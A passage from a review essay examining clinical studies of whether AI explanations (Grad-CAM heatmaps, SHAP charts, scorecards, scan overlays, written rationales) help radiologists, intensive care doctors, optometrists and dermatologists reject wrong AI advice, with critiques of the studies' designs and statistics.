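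Jabbour and colleagues may therefore have tested heatmaps under unusually favourable conditions, since the bias they built showed up plainly in the wrong place. In Chapagai and colleagues' data, about half or more of the convolutional network's reported findings were wrong, but fewer than 3% had a heatmap less concentrated on the chest than an evenly shaded map would be. Their measure is cruder than a doctor's judgement, though, because the chest region they used included bones as well as lungs, so a heatmap focused on the ribs could have counted as well placed.

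A more basic dispute is whether heatmaps reflect the model at all. *RoentMod* (2025) cites studies in which heatmaps stayed nearly identical after researchers scrambled the model's internal settings, which suggests that those maps mostly trace edges in the picture. When Chapagai and colleagues ran the same kind of check, their Grad-CAM maps changed almost completely. Their maps therefore depended on what the model had learned, but still failed to identify its errors.

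Explanations have a better record when somebody reviews the whole model before doctors use it. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that turned out to treat a priest's visit as a strong sign of imminent death. The model could have misled staff if the pattern of visits changed. *RoentMod* notes that heatmaps have also exposed visible shortcuts in medical image models, but that experts must look through large sets of them by hand. A reviewer who looked at 200 of the biased model's heatmaps for elderly patients would almost certainly notice that they all highlight the bones. She could also find the bias without heatmaps, by comparing the model's pneumonia scores with the true diagnoses of patients over 80.

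A hospital could hide doubtful predictions instead of explaining them. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) found in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* that this only partly restored clinicians' accuracy and left more patients without treatment they needed.

### Would a better explanation have worked?

An advocate of explanations could object that the 2023 trial tested heatmaps, which are a poor way to show that a model has confused age with disease. A sentence such as "high score because the patient is over 80" would have removed most of the guesswork. The researchers partly agree. According to Healthcare Dive, they think images might be a poor way to describe what a model is doing, text might be more helpful, and clinicians might need more training and experience with explanations.

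The reply is that Grad-CAM was in common use and regulators were recommending the explanations available at the time. That is a good answer if the question is whether hospitals could rely on the heatmaps they had. But finding out whether a different explanation would protect patients requires an experiment that varies the explanation while some of the model's advice is wrong.

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of 85 doctors and medical students who had training in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: the AI's suggested finding alone, with a heatmap, with a written explanation, or with both. The suggestion was right 70% of the time. The written explanations came from a model trained on radiology reports, which chose a finding and then wrote a sentence to justify it.

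Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the AI was wrong, people who saw text alone were 6.2 points less accurate than people who saw a heatmap and 7.3 points less accurate than people who saw both. Participants ranked text first on average and heatmaps last. They thought the model with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the researchers had made all the models equally accurate. They also took longer with text, at 42.8 seconds per X-ray, compared with 39.6 with a heatmap and 36.0 with the suggestion alone.

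Three radiologists rated how much factually correct information each explanation contained. When the AI's diagnosis was wrong but its explanation was comparatively accurate, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than if they had seen no explanation. An explanation can easily contain correct information and still support a wrong diagnosis, for example by correctly describing a shadow on the lung but attributing it to the wrong disease. Improving the factual quality of explanations without improving the diagnoses could therefore increase overreliance.

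Combining text with heatmaps did help when good explanations accompanied right answers and poor explanations accompanied wrong ones. Participants were then 6.3 points more accurate than with no explanation and 4.5 points more accurate than with heatmaps alone, so heatmaps alone raised accuracy by only about 2 points, even in these favorable cases. That is close to the small, uncertain recovery in the 2023 trial, where wrong scores came with visibly poor heatmaps. When the quality of the explanation did not match the correctness of the advice, heatmaps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. Clinicians at work have no panel of radiologists to tell them which kind of case they have.

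None of this text resembled the sentence about age in the objection. Kayser and colleagues' model wrote what a radiologist might write about the X-ray, so if it had a hidden age bias, it could have described a shadow in the lung without mentioning age. A sentence naming the real cause of the model's output would probably help more, but someone would first have to find that cause, and a developer who found it should fix the model.

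Different explanations may also expose different mistakes. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, radiologists used AI to judge how far a cancer had spread. In interviews, they said that one type of explanation let them check individual lesions and catch local errors, but not assess how the AI used those lesions to assign a stage. Similarly, the bone heatmaps let clinicians check which parts of the image the model had used, but not the rule linking old age to pneumonia.

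## Intensive care clinicians given treatment advice

Researchers could mark hospital clinicians right or wrong on whether a patient had pneumonia, but they can seldom do this for doses in intensive care. In sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, blood pressure can fall so low that organs begin to fail. Doctors raise it with intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. An extreme dose of either can kill the patient, but experienced doctors disagree about doses within the usual range, and nobody can tell afterwards which would have been best. Researchers who study AI advice on these doses therefore measure how much the advice changes doctors' prescriptions and whether doctors reject clearly dangerous advice.

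### How far advice moved the dose

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, recruited 86 intensive care doctors with a median of 11 years' clinical experience. Each doctor worked through 16 patient cases on a computer, the first four for practice, and set a dose of fluid and a dose of vasopressor for the next hour. In some cases they saw only the patient's data. In others they also saw the range of doses that other doctors had given to similar patients, the AI's recommended doses, or those recommended doses with an explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could compare the doses they chose.

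The advice came from the AI Clinician, a model trained on the records of 17,083 patients with sepsis. It sorts patients into 750 groups with similar measurements and recommends, for each group, the doses it estimates give the best chance of survival. The explanation listed the five measurements on which the patient was closest to the group's average.

| Shown with the patient's data | Fluid shift (ml per hour) | Vasopressor shift (mcg/kg/min) | Seconds per case |
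|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | – | – | 83 |
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 | 83 |
| AI's doses | 90 | 0.05 | 79 |
| AI's doses and explanation | 85 | 0.05 | 83 |

The shifts are average distances from the doses doctors chose without advice, and only those in the two AI conditions were statistically significant. The AI's recommendations therefore changed what doctors prescribed, but adding an explanation did not increase the effect. With the explanation, the fluid shift was 5 ml per hour smaller and the vasopressor shift was the same.

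Because a change in either direction counts as a shift, these figures don't show whether doctors moved towards the AI's dose. Some shift would appear even if the advice had no effect, since two groups of doctors rarely choose exactly the same average dose. That may be why the 70 ml shift with other doctors' doses was far from statistically significant. The results are also weak evidence that doctors trust a machine more than their colleagues, because the two sources recommended different doses.

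The explanation may have failed because it showed why the model had put a patient in a group, but not why the model recommended a particular dose for that group. A doctor who learns that her patient's age and heart rate are typical of the group has no new reason to prefer 300 ml of fluid to 100 ml. Several doctors also said the listed measurements did not seem physiologically plausible.

### Ratings of usefulness

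The doctors rated the explanations low for usefulness, at 2.22 out of 5 among those still in training and 1.97 among senior doctors. These ratings did not correlate with how closely a doctor followed the explained recommendations. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that self-reports are a doubtful way to evaluate explanations for clinicians. That is reasonable, but how closely doctors follow the AI is also an imperfect measure of usefulness. Doctors might find an explanation useful because it persuaded them either to accept a dose or to reject one, and across a group those two effects would cancel out.

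In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) also compared clinicians' opinions of the AI with their decisions. They rebuilt the AI Clinician on newer records and showed its advice to 24 intensive care clinicians at an American hospital system. Each clinician treated four patients: one without AI, one with the recommendation alone, one with a SHAP chart added, and one with a chart of alternative treatments. With the SHAP chart, clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale than with the recommendation alone, and said it gave them more confidence in their own decision. But they did not appear to agree with the AI more often.

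With 24 decisions per condition, the study could have missed a moderate change in agreement. Everyone also saw the conditions in the same order, so growing familiarity with the system may have raised the later ratings. Recordings of clinicians thinking aloud showed that some accepted only part of the advice, for example by accepting the recommended fluid but delaying the vasopressor, which neither measure captures. An explanation could affect partial acceptance without changing how often the whole decision matches the AI's.

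### Safe and unsafe advice at a simulated bedside

The London group behind the 2023 experiment also tested how dangerous advice influences doctors, using a simulated intensive care room with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports the decisions of all 38 doctors. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports where 19 of them looked, because the researchers could not collect usable eye-tracking data from the others.

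Each doctor examined six patients and chose doses, then saw the AI's recommendation and could change them. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves, making four safe and two unsafe, with extreme over- or underdosing. Four explanations appeared on the screen at the same time:

- how much better the AI rated its recommended dose than the alternatives;
- how it expected the dose to change the patient's short-term risk of death;
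- the five inputs that mattered most;
- the three past patients who had most influenced the recommendation.

Doctors looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) compared with 704 for safe advice. Average fixations on the explanations rose from 75 with safe advice to 94 with unsafe advice, but the difference was not significant, and the researchers calculated that 19 doctors were too few to detect one. Doctors also did not look significantly more at the patient's chart and monitor after unsafe advice. They had chosen a dose before seeing the AI's, so they could probably recognise an extreme recommendation by comparing it with their own.

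Doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones if the system were about to carry them out automatically. They said they would either stop or seek a senior opinion on 92% of the unsafe ones. Festor and colleagues warn that their examples were extreme, and that doctors may stop less of the unsafe advice when the errors are subtler.

The 29% of safe recommendations that doctors stopped also matter, although stopping a safe dose isn't necessarily a mistake when several doses are defensible. If 5 of every 100 recommendations were unsafe and doctors stopped safe and unsafe ones at the same rates as in the study, they would stop about 4 of the 5 unsafe recommendations, but also about 28 of the 95 safe ones. A good explanation might therefore help most by showing doctors when an unfamiliar dose is reasonable.

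The experiment can't show whether explanations changed how likely doctors were to follow unsafe advice, because every doctor saw them. Each patient's explanations were also the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe. This simplified the experiment, but it meant the explanations didn't indicate whether the advice was safe, so even studying them carefully might not have helped a doctor reject an unsafe dose.

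An experiment on prescribing antidepressants had a more suitable design. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, five specialists first judged which drugs suited each patient, and researchers then combined correct and incorrect recommendations with different forms of explanation. Nagendran and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that explanations did not protect clinicians from intentionally poor advice. Clinicians may also ignore explanations they don't have to read. According to *AI support shifts antibiotic switching decisions*, UK clinicians deciding when to move patients from intravenous to oral antibiotics often disregarded incorrect recommendations but seldom used the available explanations.

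Doctors in the simulated room rated the explanations highly, at 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, although they rated the list of influential past patients only 1.4. Ratings did not correlate with how much doctors looked at each explanation. This does not prove that the ratings were wrong, because a doctor can understand a clear bar chart at a glance but may look at a confusing block of text for a long time and get no help from it.

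### Why two methods can give different reasons

Clinicians usually see an explanation from whichever method the developer chose, but another method might have given different reasons for the same output. Suppose a model scores a patient's risk of deteriorating from two measurements. Every patient starts with 10 points. The model adds 40 if lactate, which can rise when tissues are short of oxygen, is above 4, and 1 for each unit of blood pressure below 70. A patient with a lactate of 6 and a blood pressure of 55 scores 10 + 40 + 15 = 65.

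| What the method measures | Lactate | Blood pressure | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points added compared with a typical patient (lactate 1, pressure 80) | 40 | 15 | Lactate |
| Change in points if the measurement moves by one unit | 0 | 1 | Blood pressure |

SHAP gives the upper row if its reference is the typical patient. A method that uses only the model's behaviour very close to this patient gives the lower row, because lactate would still be above 4 after a small change. LIME would also rank blood pressure higher if its altered copies of the patient's data stayed close enough to the original, but might rank lactate higher if they varied more widely.

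Both rankings describe the model correctly, but a doctor could draw the wrong conclusion from either. She might expect from the SHAP ranking that a slight fall in lactate would lower the score, but a fall from 6 to 5 would leave it at 65. The other ranking might lead her to decide that lactate is irrelevant, although it accounts for most of the patient's extra risk.

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) shows that this difference is general. Eight popular methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP), all approximate the model around one case. They differ in which nearby cases they consider and how they measure the approximation's error. The paper proves that no method can perform best for every choice of nearby cases.

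*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) goes further and argues that a reader can deduce nothing about a model from a single explanation of this kind without also knowing that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable for similar inputs. In the example, the lactate ranking is a safe guide only for someone who knows about the threshold at 4. Like Rudin's objection to imperfect explanations, this argument doesn't rule out a practical benefit.

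### How practitioners handle the disagreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. The data scientists looked for differences in which features ranked highest, in their order, and in whether a feature pushed the output up or down. One described two explanations that disagreed on whether a past bankruptcy counted for or against denying a loan.

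Krishna and colleagues then measured disagreement among six methods. They trained a neural network on the COMPAS data, using seven features for each defendant. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two feature rankings tended to run in opposite directions for some defendants. The methods appeared to agree more when the researchers counted only the features shared between their top fives, but any two lists of five drawn from seven features must share at least three.

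The methods disagreed more on news articles, where every word is a feature. Most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. But LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely when they ranked large regions of a photograph, so disagreement depends on the data as well as the methods.

In a separate test, 25 researchers and industry practitioners compared conflicting charts for the same prediction and said which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. They preferred KernelSHAP in two-thirds of the disagreements that involved it, but a popular method is not necessarily the right one for the question. Since people who build models had no reliable way to choose, a doctor with a deteriorating patient is unlikely to do better.

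### Critical care staff shown conflicting explanations

Clinicians may not need to resolve the disagreement if it doesn't affect what they do next. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. The researchers showed the clinicians alerts from a model that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, that a patient's condition will trigger the hospital's early-warning system. For each patient, two explanation methods each listed the three main factors behind the alert.

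For one patient, one method ranked the vital sign that later triggered the alarm as the top factor, while the other method did not list it. For another patient, both methods listed the right sign but ranked it differently. These conflicts did not greatly concern the participants as long as the alert was accurate. They would examine the patient anyway, and some pointed out that different evidence often leads to the same clinical decision. Six participants said they would trust an accurate prediction more than an accurate explanation.

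This makes sense for an alert, since the doctor would go to see the patient in response to either list. It is less reassuring for treatment, because the doctor might have reason to give different amounts of fluid if one explanation points to low blood pressure and another to failing kidneys. One senior doctor in the study said he would trust such a tool to list patients who need attention, but not to choose drugs and doses.

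All the alerts in the interviews were correct, so the study doesn't show how clinicians would respond to conflicting reasons for a false alarm. Three participants worried that ambiguous factors could confuse them. Rahman and colleagues suggest that discrepancies can encourage healthy scepticism, but they recorded what participants said about the scenarios and did not measure whether discrepancies helped anyone reject a wrong alert.

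### What clinicians say they prefer

Clinicians who compare types of explanation tend to prefer SHAP. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany about a prototype that warns of worsening heart failure. All 15 saw the same patient's risk explained in three ways. Twelve ranked SHAP first, mostly because they could take in its coloured bars quickly. "What if" tables, which showed changes in blood results that would lower the predicted risk, came second. Anchors, which gave a rule with two blood results, came third.

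The participants' comments show that a favourable opinion does not prove understanding. Some did not know what a SHAP value was until the interviewer explained it. Six misread the separate "what if" scenarios as the patient's results over time. Others valued the tables of scenarios as a guide to treatment, but colleagues warned that the suggested changes might be impossible or unwise. For instance, the model's predicted risk fell when haemoglobin rose, which might prompt a doctor to give an unnecessary transfusion. The pattern the model found in blood results does not establish that changing a result would help the patient.

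Participants also wanted explanations to both match their expectations and add something new. Ten praised SHAP for agreeing with their own clinical view, and ten criticised the Anchors rule as too simple or obvious. One said, "I don't need the AI to restate it." An explanation that only confirms a doctor's opinion may please her but gives her little reason to change a wrong decision. Haas and colleagues recommend showing SHAP first and offering more detail on request. This would suit participants' stated preferences, but they did not test whether it improves decisions.

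In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) asked ten doctors in Pavia, Italy, for their opinions of different explanations and whether they agreed with the model. Each doctor reviewed ten real COVID-19 patients and a prediction of whether each patient needed hospital care. The doctors rated three approaches: SHAP; a small decision tree fitted around the case; and a Bayesian network, an inherently interpretable model that links factors by probabilities. SHAP scored highest for being easy to understand and for helping the doctor decide. Infectious disease specialists preferred SHAP in 72% of cases. Emergency doctors preferred it in 44% and the decision tree in 36%. One emergency doctor said that the tree resembled the mental flowcharts used in that specialty.

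The doctors agreed with 86% of the predictions, although the researchers had chosen the cases so that half the predictions were wrong. Even if the doctors agreed with all 50 correct predictions, they must also have agreed with at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones, or 72%. Evidently, people can rate explanations highly as support for decisions while accepting much wrong advice.

Bergomi and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, but their study can't show that the explanations caused it, because there was no prediction-only condition and the doctors gave their verdict after seeing all three explanations. The study also defined "wrong" as different from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, and comments from two of the doctors suggest that many of these cases were borderline. The researchers recommend that future studies record each clinician's decision before and after every explanation,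 which would show whether the explanation clinicians like best is the one that helps them catch errors.

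## Optometrists deciding on glaucoma referrals

The doctors in the simulated intensive care room could spot an extreme dose because they already had a fair idea of the right one. Optometrists often have less information to judge by with glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve and may cause no symptoms until sight is lost. In primary care, they have to decide which patients need to see a specialist urgently. An AI trained on clinical records may be much better than they are at identifying high-risk patients.

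Gomez, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The explainable AI dilemma under knowledge imbalance in specialist AI*, tested whether explanations helped 87 optometrists make glaucoma referral decisions in an online study. The optometrists were right 51% of the time on their own and 60% of the time with AI. The AI alone was right 80% of the time, so they would have done better on average by following its every recommendation. Adding explanations to the recommendations did not improve the optometrists' accuracy.

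### A SHAP chart and a scorecard

The AI used routine eye-care data to predict whether a patient would need glaucoma surgery, which the researchers used as a stand-in for high risk. The experiment compared two ways of explaining its predictions. The post-hoc explanation gave a SHAP score for each piece of patient data. The other was a scorecard, an inherently interpretable model that adds up points for a patient's findings.

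Suppose a scorecard gives 2 points for high eye pressure, 3 for marked loss of side vision and 1 for a thin cornea, and recommends urgent referral at 4 points or more. A patient with high pressure and marked loss of side vision scores 5. If the optometrist suspects that the pressure reading was faulty, she can subtract 2 points and see that the score falls to 3, too low for urgent referral. The scorecard would give exactly the same result if the pressure were recorded as normal. Subtracting a SHAP score, however, can give the wrong answer, as it did for the fraud score with the foreign address.

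If explanations fall short because they misdescribe the model, the scorecard should therefore have an advantage. This experiment is rare in showing both kinds of explanation to the same professionals. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the explanation, because a scorecard is itself a model, and swapping it for a SHAP chart changes the model too.

*Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short* (Gomez, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, describes the design. Every optometrist worked under all four conditions: no AI, the AI's recommendation alone, the recommendation with SHAP, and the recommendation with the scorecard. Each condition had five patients, and the AI's advice was wrong for one of the five in each AI condition. The patients without AI always came first, so practice may account for some of the nine-point gain from AI. Practice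 can't have affected the comparison between explanations in the same way, because all three AI conditions came later.

### Where the 20 points went

An optometrist who accepted all the advice would have scored 80%. The team scored 60%, so the optometrists must have rejected some correct advice. Of every 100 recommendations, 80 were right and 20 were wrong. If the optometrists caught none of the mistakes, they must have rejected 20 of the right recommendations. If they caught half, which would add 10 correct decisions, they must have rejected 30.

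This also means that at most a third of their disagreements with the AI were justified, because in the best case they caught all 20 mistakes and rejected 40 correct recommendations. Someone who reversed a random third of the AI's recommendations and accepted the rest would also score 60%.

Both kinds of explanation brought the optometrists closer to the AI's referrals, which Gomez and colleagues describe as anchoring bias, a tendency to stay too near the first answer one sees. With this AI, some anchoring would be useful. If explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong recommendations by 5 percentage points, the optometrists would make four more correct decisions and one more mistake per 100 patients, a net gain of 3 points. With 435 decisions in each condition, chance could easily move the difference between two conditions by 6 points, so the experiment's finding of no improvement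 does not rule out a 3-point gain.

The post-hoc explanations also increased overreliance on wrong advice. This is the experiment's most direct evidence for preferring an inherently interpretable model, and it fits Rudin's case against post-hoc explanations. But it rests on one wrong recommendation per optometrist in each condition, or 87 decisions, compared with 348 on right advice. The scorecard did not raise accuracy either, so an explanation that is true to the model by construction is apparently not enough to improve decisions.

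### The same result under two titles

The 2024 title says that explainable AI enhances referrals, while the 2025 paper says that explanations did not enhance performance. Both papers report the same main accuracy figures, 50.8% and 59.9%, which the later one rounds to 51% and 60%. The claims differ because "explainable AI" in the 2024 title means the recommendation and explanation together, compared with no AI, while the 2025 conclusion is about what explanations add to the recommendation.

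The description of the optometrists' agreement with the AI also changed between versions. Gomez first reported that people deviated more from the AI's recommendations when they had no explanation, which makes explanations sound beneficial. The published abstract describes the same tendency as anchoring and reports it alongside the rise in overreliance. Both descriptions are defensible, but the later one is more useful to a clinic deciding whether to pay for explanations, because the gain in the first title could have come entirely from the AI's predictions.

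### What an optometrist can check

Gomez and colleagues attribute the problem to a knowledge imbalance. The optometrist has clinical experience and knows the patient's circumstances. The AI has learned from specialist data, but it relies on assumptions that may not hold in a particular practice. Explanations were supposed to let the optometrist compare the AI's reasons with her own experience. In *Mitigating knowledge imbalance in AI-advised decision-making through collaborative user involvement* (Gomez, Unberath and Huang, 2023), two of the same researchers had already explored involving the user more closely as a remedy.

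Checking the reason for a prediction can take the same knowledge as making the prediction. An optometrist who sees that high eye pressure raised the predicted risk will probably agree, because every optometrist knows that high pressure is a bad sign. She would agree just as readily if the prediction were wrong. To catch the mistake, she would need to know how much that pressure changes the odds of surgery in a patient of this age with this much damage, and if she knew that, she would hardly need the AI. The scorecard has the same limitation, because she can check that the points add up but not whether lost vision should count for 3 of them.

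A user in this position can still take the explanation as a sign of competence because it mentions relevant factors, such as eye pressure and side vision. That impression might reasonably raise her trust in the model as a whole, but it won't help her tell its right recommendations from its wrong ones.

The experiment probably made the imbalance worse than it would be in a clinic. Optometrists working online could not examine the patient again or ask whether she had been taking her eye drops, so they had little of the context that explanations were meant to help them apply. The AI was also trained to predict surgery, but an optometrist may sensibly refer a patient to a specialist at once even if drops later control the disease and nobody operates. If the optometrists' decisions were scored against the same outcome, some of the 49% of unaided decisions that counted as wrong may have been good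 practice.

### Optometrists who knew more than the AI

*Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs* (Carmichael, Costanza and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 30 optometrists at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London diagnosed retinal disease in 30 patients from eye scans, retinal photographs and basic clinical information. They assessed ten patients without AI, ten with the AI's probabilities for each diagnosis, and ten with those probabilities plus a coloured overlay marking abnormal features on the scan. The researchers deliberately chose many cases where the AI was wrong or undecided, and its diagnosis matched the hospital's for only 70% of patients.

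In this AI, one algorithm marks features such as fluid or scar tissue, and another uses those marks to suggest a diagnosis. The overlay showed the optometrists those marks, so they saw an actual stage of the model's working rather than a post-hoc heatmap.

The optometrists were right 81% of the time without AI, 75% with the AI's diagnosis, and 68% when they also had the overlay. The published counts show how often they followed the AI's advice when it was right and when it was wrong.

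| Out of 300 decisions | AI diagnosis | AI diagnosis and overlay |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis accepted | 199 of 210 (95%) | 174 of 210 (83%) |
| Wrong diagnosis accepted | 58 of 90 (64%) | 53 of 90 (59%) |
| Disagreements with the AI | 43 | 73 |
| Disagreements in which the optometrist was right | 25 (58%) | 30 (41%) |

With the overlay, the optometrists disagreed with the AI far more often, but most of the extra disagreements were mistakes. They became less selective about when to overrule the AI, whereas the loan evaluators who saw an algorithm's reasons had become more selective.

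Two patients account for 16 of the 25 correct diagnoses lost with the overlay. One had a healthy eye, which the AI correctly classified as healthy, but the overlay coloured in small traces of a membrane on the retina, and seven of the 30 optometrists diagnosed a membrane. The other had the dry form of macular degeneration, an age-related disease of the central retina. The AI correctly classified it as dry, but the overlay marked possible pockets of fluid, and 11 optometrists diagnosed the wet form. Without an overlay, 29 of the 30 optometrists were right about each of the two matching patients.

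The overlay may have been correct in both cases. The people who labelled its training scans had to mark every trace of a feature, even if it did not matter clinically. The diagnostic algorithm had learned from experts which traces to disregard, but the overlay did not show the optometrists which ones those were. Carmichael and colleagues add that even specialists could plausibly have disagreed with the hospital's diagnosis of these two scans.

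A bigger concern about the design is that all 30 optometrists saw the overlay on the same ten patients. The researchers matched the three sets of patients for diagnosis and difficulty, but the scans shown with the overlay may still have been harder, which could explain part of the fall from 75% to 68%. Showing each scan with the overlay to half the optometrists and without it to the other half would have separated the effect of the overlay from the difficulty of the scans.

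Optometrists reported more trust in the AI when they saw the overlay, even though the AI was right equally often with and without it and they followed its advice less. This fits the idea that people treat an explanation as a sign of competence. Less experienced optometrists trusted the AI more than their colleagues did, but experience made no significant difference to accuracy. In a skin diagnosis experiment that the paper cites, by contrast, less experienced clinicians gained most from an accurate AI.

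Explanations had opposite effects on the two groups of optometrists. Those judging glaucoma, who did little better than chance without the AI, agreed with it more when they saw its explanations. The Moorfields optometrists, who could read a scan well, agreed with it less when they saw the overlay. Knowledge of the subject seems to determine whether an explanation leads to agreement or disagreement, but the explanations also differed too much for the comparison to be more than suggestive. The explanations didn't make either group better at choosing which advice to reject.

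### When an explanation saves time

Explanations have helped more where an eye specialist can check them at a glance. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied six ophthalmologists looking for early diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Their model divides a photograph of the retina into small overlapping patches, scores each one for signs of disease, and averages the scores to make its prediction. The explanation was up to 12 boxes drawn around the highest-scoring patches.

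| Ophthalmologists saw | Correct | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 61% | 15.2 |
| With the AI's prediction and confidence | 76% | 15.9 |
| With prediction, confidence and boxes | 79% | 11.7 |

The boxes cut the time per image by about a quarter compared with the prediction alone, whereas the fraud analysts became slower with two of their three explanation methods. Most of the gain in accuracy came from the prediction. The boxes added another 3 points, which was not significant. They seemed to help more with mild disease, where accuracy rose from 62% to 73%, but that difference could also be chance.

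A box is much easier to check than a SHAP score because it shows an ophthalmologist where to look for a tiny bleed, and she can see whether there is one. The model's boxes were also better placed than boxes drawn from a post-hoc method on a standard network. On test images from the same source as the training data, 94% of the model's boxes contained a lesion that specialists had marked, compared with 66% of the post-hoc boxes. On images from an Indian dataset, the figures were 80% and 14%. The ophthalmologists never worked with the post-hoc boxes, so the study does not show how much the better placement helped them.

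Three of the six readers were authors of the paper and had earlier marked lesions on images from the same collection. Practice might also explain some of the saving if the readers did the tasks in the order of the table, although it would be odd for practice to have no effect until the last task. The readers were no less accurate with the boxes when the model was wrong, but that comparison covers only 15 images per task.

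Other studies of eye specialists don't settle how explanations affect the time they take. *Artificial intelligence based prediction of first recurrence* recorded how long ophthalmologists took to predict whether macular degeneration would return, but they got the AI's score and a heatmap together in the last of five sessions, so any change in speed could be due to either. *Efficiency Pitfalls of Explainable AI in Clinical Diagnostic and Treatment Human-AI Workflows* (2026) covers ophthalmologists' treatment decisions as well as the grading of photographs. A box around a lesion may show that the disease is there without helping them decide what to do about it.

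## Dermatologists given explanations in their own vocabulary

The boxes that helped the eye specialists showed them where to look but did not name what the model had found. Dermatologists already use a list of visual features, such as black dots around the edge of a spot, to tell melanoma from a harmless mole, so skin cancer researchers can design explanations that name those features. If explanations fail elsewhere because experts can't connect them with what they know, explanations in these terms should do better. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* found 26 papers on explainable AI for skin cancer, but only eight explained with text built on concepts familiar to dermatologists, while 17 used images.

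### How the system was trained

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), Chanda, Hauser and colleagues asked 14 dermatologists to annotate 3,611 magnified images of biopsy-confirmed melanomas and moles. The dermatologists, who knew each diagnosis, chose the features that supported it from a list of ten for melanoma and eight for moles, and outlined each one on the image.

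The researchers then trained a neural network to predict the features instead of the diagnosis. A fixed rule supplies the diagnosis: melanoma if the network detects at least two melanoma features. Training also penalised the network when its Grad-CAM heatmap for a feature missed the area that the dermatologists had outlined. The penalty was one minus the Dice overlap:

$$\text{Dice}=\frac{2\times\text{shared area}}{\text{heatmap area}+\text{outlined area}}$$

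Two areas of 100 pixels that share 50 have an overlap of 0.5, so the penalty is also 0.5. On the screen, the clinician sees the names of the detected features, an outline around each, and a note of whether the evidence is strong. The designers used outlines because the dermatologists they consulted said that coloured heatmaps hid the lesion.

This explanation is only partly post-hoc. The model uses the named features to reach its diagnosis, so a doctor who reads that it detected grey patterns and white lines knows why it classified the lesion as a melanoma. The outlines come from Grad-CAM, a post-hoc method, although training shaped them. The explanation does not show how the network recognises each feature, and the output labelled "grey patterns" could respond to something that often accompanies them. The design did not reduce balanced accuracy, which was 81%, compared with 80% for a standard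 network.

A later version of the system is less transparent. To learn from images without annotations, it predicts the diagnosis and the features through two separate outputs, so the diagnosis no longer follows from the features by rule. An example screen in the later study's preprint (2024) still displays a message that the AI predicted melanoma "because of" a feature.

An explanation in clinical terms can still be wrong. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained 16 image models, each to detect one known skin feature, and checked whether explanation methods could identify that feature. A common post-hoc method for finding concepts in a model succeeded for 11 of the 16. *ReCAP* (2026) concludes that a correct diagnosis does not imply a reliable explanation.

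### More confidence and trust, but no clear gain in accuracy

In the 2024 reader study, 116 clinicians, nearly all dermatologists or dermatologists in training, diagnosed the same 14 lesions three times, at least two weeks apart. They worked first without AI, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis and its explanation. The second phase is a true prediction-only condition because the same model supplied the diagnoses in the third phase.

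| Measure | No AI | AI diagnosis | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreed with the AI | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreed when the AI was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |
| Confidence in own diagnosis (1–10) | – | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Trust in the AI's decision (1–10) | – | 6.7 | 7.0 |

The AI's diagnosis raised the dermatologists' accuracy by 6 percentage points. The explanation added another 0.9 points, which was not significant (P = 0.34). The explanation did significantly increase their confidence and trust, the two effects named in the paper's title.

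The paper reports those rises as 12.25% and 17.52%, but the average scores it gives went up by only about a quarter of a point each, or 3 to 4%. The larger figures are probably averages of the percentage change in each judgment. Such averages exaggerate gains. If one doctor's trust goes from 2 to 4 (up 100%) and another's from 4 to 2 (down 50%), the average change is +25%, although average trust has not changed.

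Explanations also did not visibly help the clinicians reject the AI's mistakes. Agreement with wrong diagnoses rose by 4.8 points (interval −1.2 to 10.9), so it may not have changed, but a large fall is very unlikely.

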